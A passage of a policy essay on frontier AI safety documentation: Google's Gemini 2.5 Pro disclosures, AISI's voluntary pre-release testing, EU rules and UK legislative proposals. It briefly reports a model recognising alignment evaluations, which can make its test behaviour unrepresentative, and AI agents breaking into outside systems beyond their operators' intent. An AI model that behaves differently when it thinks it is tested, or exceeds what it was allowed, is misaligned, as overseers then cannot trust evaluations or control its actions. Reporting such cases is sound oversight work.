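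The strongest accusation concerns **government involvement**. Paragraph VIII gives governments as its first example of outsiders whose role a company should explain, and Google left a direct question about this unanswered in April. Its later documents mentioned outside testers without disclosing whether AISI was one of them, so a reader who wanted to know whether any government had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro had to wait until August for an answer. Google could argue that the paragraph lets a company describe its process in general terms without naming each model's testers. PauseAI calls Google's silence an explicit violation, which is slightly too strong because paragraph VIII also has no deadline. Still, the silence is very hard to reconcile with a promise to explain the role of governments.

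Google's August statement was also easy to misread. It described checks by AISI and others as "part of our development process", which suggests that they took place before the release. Without Google's further answer to TIME, readers would probably have believed that AISI had tested the model before the public used it.

**The experimental label.** Giving a model to hundreds of millions of people is deployment in the ordinary sense. Google's own documents also undermine the distinction between an experiment and a later product, because the scores in the April card for the "Preview" came from the March "Experimental" version, and in May Google renamed the model in that card to match. But of the disputed paragraphs, only paragraph I depends on when deployment happens, and Google says it had done its tests by then. If so, it didn't need the label as an excuse under the Seoul commitments.

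Other signatories published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 more than a month after its July release, according to TIME. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that OpenAI declined to write a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That excuse has some basis in the Seoul text, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Google could not have used it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as the best model available. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is in London.

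### What today's EU rules would have required

Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the EU duties began, so Google has until August 2027 to meet them for that model. The table below assumes instead that the current rules already applied in March 2025 and that Google had signed the Code of Practice, as it has since done. It also assumes that the March release counted as the EU launch, which the "experimental" label would probably not have prevented, and that training used more than 10^25 operations, which is very likely although the two model cards don't give a figure.

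| Date in 2025 | What Google did | What the Act or the Code would have required by then |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | | A confirmed Framework, at the latest |
| 25 March | Released the model without a safety document | A finished risk assessment and technical file; a published training content summary; a Model Report, or an interim one, for the AI Office |
| 15 April | | The full Model Report for the AI Office, if Google had used the delay |
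| 16 April | Published the first model card | |
| 28 April | Published the longer card | |
| Late June | Published the technical report | |
| Late September | | An updated Model Report, unless an exception applied |

The AI Office would have received the full report at least a day before the public saw the first card. The report would have included all relevant test results, so officials should have learned about the cyber alert. They would also have received any available reports from qualified independent evaluators, or an explanation of why Google had used none.

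Under the Code, Google couldn't have relied mainly on its tests of Gemini 2.0, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was so much more capable that it wouldn't have counted as similarly safe. Google would have needed to do a full assessment of the new model before launch.

Under the EU rules, the public might have learned no more about safety than it did in March 2025, because Google might not have had to publish a summary of its Model Report. Google also wouldn't have had to tell the public whether AISI had tested the model. The rules would have informed officials in Brussels, but the lawmakers had complained mainly about what Google told the public. UK officials would have had no right to read the report.

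### What AISI sees and what it publishes

The UK government announced the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in October 2023 and gave it a leading role in the testing plan agreed at Bletchley. The plan didn't create any power to demand a model. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four big developers that had agreed to testing before release had not yet given the institute access. Google provided earlier versions of Gemini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a company can cooperate on one model and then delay access to the next until it may be too late to add a safeguard or postpone the launch.

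Companies also influence how much AISI can learn. A developer can offer an early version that it later changes, allow only a few days of testing, or leave the model's safeguards switched on. The EU's AI Office can demand a model's parameters or source code, but AISI has to negotiate for them.

AISI recently tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and published a finding in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), within a month of Anthropic announcing the finished model. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model that does this may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a reassuring result may not be reliable even if AISI receives the model early and tests it well.

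This example shows that AISI can publish findings that a developer might not welcome. But neither the Bletchley plan nor the Seoul commitments gives the public a right to AISI's results. At Bletchley, governments agreed to share the outcomes of evaluations with other countries "where relevant", which doesn't mean publishing them. AISI presumably decides what goes into its own reports, within any confidentiality terms it accepted in return for access. The developer decides what its system card includes about AISI's tests.

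AISI also has to consider its future access. If it published a harsh report over a company's objections, the company could refuse to provide its next model. This doesn't mean that AISI hides bad results. Some details, such as a method for getting past a safeguard, should stay private. But the public can't tell from AISI's silence about a model whether it didn't test the model, found nothing of concern, or reported a problem privately to the developer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public learned from Google's answer to a journalist when AISI had received the model.

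### Whether the commitments still stand

The UK government last updated its page on the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, to add the new signatories. Since then, neither the government nor any signatory seems to have announced that the commitments have lapsed. Google said in August 2025 that it was fulfilling them.

Google's practice has improved in some respects. Google DeepMind now publishes separate safety reports with the full results of its evaluations, and summarises them in its model cards. It also keeps revising its framework, most recently in April 2026. On Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, the card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 18 November 2025, the day the model came out. However, Google doesn't seem to have published the timetable the lawmakers requested, so it could delay the next card without breaking a specific promise.

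The UK government doesn't appear to have decided whether Google kept its commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Seoul text doesn't require it to do so. If a similar dispute arose over another model, lawmakers could again write to the company, and the company could again reply that it had done what it promised.

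## Whether the UK should require safety documentation before release

No UK statute requires companies to write safety reports on advanced AI models, give them to an authority or publish them. In November 2026 a committee of MPs called for legislation on AI safety. The government shares several of the committee's aims but opposes compulsory testing before release, mainly because it fears that the UK would lose access to the best models if it legislated alone. That risk is a serious objection to making companies wait for a test, but a weak objection to making them hand over a document they already prepare for the EU.

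### What UK law covers

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". General laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, can still apply to products that use AI. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates it. The committee also criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. A recruitment agency might therefore be liable for a tool that unfairly rejects applicants, even if the model's developer knew far more about the bias.

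The UK statute closest to a documentation requirement is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which required ministers to publish a report on how AI developers use copyright works, with proposals on what developers should disclose about this. Developers themselves didn't have to publish anything. The EU does require each provider to publish a summary of its training content. Even a similar UK rule would cover a model's training content but not its behaviour.

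### The proposals of 2026

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but no such law followed. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety". The peer thought the UK feared impeding growth. The Guardian reported on 18 September that Keir Starmer's government had planned to make testing before release compulsory, but that the plan lapsed.

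By then Andy Burnham was prime minister, and AI agents had broken into outside systems over the summer. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In her letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". AISI itself had reported one of the cases he mentioned, so the problem wasn't limited to private developers.

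The government announced new measures on 12 October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Many concern defence, such as using AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems. In the measure closest to safety documentation, ministers would consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules. They didn't specify who would report, to whom or by when, and planned to settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". They were also considering using the bill to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so a reporting duty might fall on a water company that uses an AI agent rather than on the agent's developer.

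None of these measures obliges a developer to write or submit a safety report. Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but this was advice. On the same day, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with companies to develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

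The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already written to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. The question matters because OpenAI declined to write a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

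All four companies gave evidence on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). They appeared after former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who said they had left over safety concerns. AISI and senior officials spoke last. The committee published its report, which called for legislation, on 18 November. Labour, the governing party, holds seven of the committee's 11 seats. The government normally has two months to respond, which would be until 18 January 2027.

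On 30 November, Burnham moved closer to the committee's position. He told MPs that developers must be transparent about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, published the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) and thought the principles echoed his committee's report. But Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation about global guardrails and didn't promise a UK law.

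On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. The next day the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that the law should not require independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*).

### The committee's ten gaps

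The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The table below sets each one beside the nearest EU rule.

| Gap in the UK | Nearest EU rule | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Companies define their own risk tiers | Code of Practice |
| Statutory powers for model access | The Commission can demand access to evaluate a model | AI Act |
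| Independent verification of safety claims | Companies use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Code of Practice |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Companies assess risks throughout a model's life, but coverage of purely internal models is disputed | AI Act |
| Safety evidence before release | Companies give the AI Office a Model Report by launch | Code of Practice |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Companies report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | AI Act |
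| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | AI Act |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Open models with systemic risk must meet the full duties | AI Act |
| Liability and redress | The Commission can fine providers, but fines don't compensate victims | AI Act |
| Protection for whistleblowers | The AI Office accepts confidential reports | AI Office practice |

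The committee wants legislation targeted at known risks and a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. It also recommends digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause harm, and an international convention. It thinks none of these would be enough on its own, and asks the government to explain how existing and new laws would work together.

Brackwater, the invented company in Leeds, could launch its model Heron 2 in Britain without recording any safety results. If it also launched in France, it would need a technical file that included its evaluation results. As a signatory to the Code, it would also have to give the AI Office a Model Report by launch.

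A duty to prevent harm would partly close this gap. Brackwater would probably keep records showing that it had tested for risks and acted on the results, so that it could defend itself if someone used Heron 2 to attack a hospital's computers. However, officials would see those records before the launch only if the law also required Brackwater to submit them by a particular date. Such a rule would be stricter than the AI Act, which sets no such date.

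In its summary, the committee calls the gap an absence of "safety-proof evidence". If this means a company must prove its model safe, the standard would be very hard to meet. The Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) describes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A law could more realistically require a company to report what it tested, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. This is roughly what the Code requires in a Model Report.

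If AISI considers a model dangerous and its developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to release it. The committee objects because it believes a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. An independent check would help officials make those decisions, since they would otherwise have to rely mainly on tests the developer designed and ran.

Byrne gave Burnham a recent example of the limits of voluntary scrutiny. METR, an outside evaluator, had estimated how far AI had accelerated research inside Anthropic, but the company redacted much of the evidence in METR's report on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. This is a legitimate concern, but the redactions also meant that the public couldn't check METR's conclusion. A statutory verifier could see the redacted evidence in confidence and report to ministers, though the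 public would still have to trust the verifier's judgement.

The EU has only partly solved this problem, since a signatory that looks for an outside evaluator and can't appoint one can go without. Money is one reason qualified people are scarce. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Metreweli contrasted annual worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion with AISI's £80 million a year. The worldwide figure presumably includes a great deal of spending on chips and data centres, and AISI doesn't need to match it to check a few dozen models. The committee also sees a commercial opportunity for British companies to sell testing and assurance services abroad.

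AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees. The committee points out that this doesn't guarantee access before release, and the delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example. A statutory power would let officials demand access, as the European Commission already can.

An access power would be harder to enforce than a duty to submit a report. If a company in California refused to hand over an unreleased model, the UK could threaten to keep the finished product off the British market, but this would work only if the company valued its British customers more than keeping the model to itself. The government's main objection therefore applies directly to the committee's proposal on access.

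### Whether it matters that the models are foreign

Reynolds argues that no country could pass a law of this kind on its own, because much of the AI race is between the United States and China. He thinks having rules without AI companies to apply them to is no better than having the companies without rules.

The committee agrees with him that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models and are "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". But Byrne replied to Reynolds, Constantin reports, that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The AI Act takes this approach, covering foreign companies that place models on the EU market. Metreweli compared AI testing with safety assessments in aviation and pharmaceuticals, industries where countries routinely set conditions for foreign products.

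California, a single American state, already requires developers of the most advanced models to publish reports on them, which also weakens the claim that one country can't act alone. However, the UK has less power than California over Anthropic and OpenAI, which have their headquarters in the state and can't easily leave.

A UK requirement would have the least power over models that anyone can download. The committee warns that Chinese developers increasingly release such models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control afterwards. A Chinese company with no British office or customers could ignore a UK reporting duty, and people in the UK could still download its model. Legislators could instead place duties on cloud companies that host the model or businesses that build products with it, but these companies might know little about how it was trained. These limits are a good reason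 to seek an international agreement as well as a UK requirement, but they don't justify exempting companies that sell directly to British customers.

### The risk of losing access

Reynolds fears that the UK could take a legal step and find that it has "lost access to the frontier models". Business Quarter notes that British organisations increasingly rely on AI from foreign companies. Reynolds is worried partly about security, and argues that the country needs the most capable models to defend itself against the risks they create. If attackers had a better model than the people protecting the electricity grid, a strict law could make Britain less safe.

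Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK creates a new regulator, The Guardian reported. A company may be willing to show AISI a flawed prototype today because AISI can't punish the company for it. If AISI had to pass its findings to a regulator, the company might not share a model until its lawyers had approved it. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would help only if companies trusted that the two were separate.

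Both concerns are reasonable, but the EU's experience gives some reassurance about the first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published EU training summaries for their models, even though the Commission can now fine them. Many of the same companies also signed a Code that asks for far more information about safety. The EU has about 450 million people and the UK has 69 million, so companies have a stronger reason to accept the EU's rules. But the size of the British market would matter less if the UK asked for the same documents, because Anthropic, for example, would have little reason to withdraw Claude from Britain over a report it had already written for the EU.

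The UK could also lose access without passing any law. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) describes a parliamentary committee's warning, prompted by American restrictions, that foreign powers could remove access to key technologies. The government could reply that this makes good relations with Washington even more important. President Trump may well treat a British law as an attack on American companies, which is probably the most likely way for a modest UK law to cause serious trouble. But the same reasoning would rule out any safety rule that the White House disliked.

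### Whether voluntary testing works

AISI has achieved a lot without legal powers. It tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours. Companies also benefit from voluntary testing, because a skilled government team may find problems they missed. If testing were compulsory, companies might provide only the minimum the law requires.

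However, voluntary testing depends on foreign politicians as well as companies. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. The administration then reversed its position. The following day, the British government announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and "the US Government". A future administration could change the US position again.

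The committee can cite this episode as proof that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee anything. Reynolds can reply that a UK statute wouldn't have helped, because American companies would have been unlikely to defy their own government to obey a British one. He is probably right about unreleased models, but if AISI couldn't test a model, a law would still have let officials require the developer's own test results before the model went on sale in Britain.

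In a letter that Burnham read to MPs, AISI warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although it remained highly uncertain about this. If they do, the UK may not have time to wait and see whether voluntary cooperation is enough.

### Waiting for the G20

The government's alternative is an international agreement. The UK holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham plans to propose a Manchester Compact on AI safety that would cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification. A successful agreement would be much better than a UK-only law because companies couldn't escape it by favouring another market. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the UK needs support from the United States and China, and either could delay a deal for years.

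Burnham has kept the option of introducing protections before the negotiations end, which is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law. The committee recommends both domestic law and diplomacy, and has asked for evidence on how the UK could help to secure a global convention in 2027. A domestic reporting rule might help the negotiations, because British diplomats could show other countries a working example.

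### A narrower duty

Much of this debate concerns compulsory testing, the most demanding option. It requires giving an outside team access to the model, time to examine it and perhaps a way to delay the launch if the results are bad. A reporting duty would require none of these. Parliament could require any company that offers a model with systemic risk in the UK to give the government a safety report by the day of release, and could let companies submit their EU Model Report instead of writing a new one.

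Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would have to send an existing document to one more recipient. They might worry about leaks, so the law would need strict confidentiality rules. Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, would have more work, but it should already have most of the material from the risk assessments that the AI Act requires. Brackwater would also have to report on Heron 2 if it sold the model only in Britain, where it currently has no such duty.

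AISI could use a report to decide which models to test first and what to look for. If a developer refused to cooperate with a test, officials would still have its written account of the risks to compare with what the model did after release. But a report wouldn't replace testing, because a company could omit a bad result and officials might not notice without examining the model themselves.

The government could still object that even this small step might provoke the US government. It could reduce that risk by consulting American officials first and using the EU's definitions and deadlines, so that American companies faced no new tests or formats. It could also start with confidential reports and decide on publication later. This would disappoint people who want to read the evidence for themselves, but officials would no longer depend on a developer's goodwill to see it.
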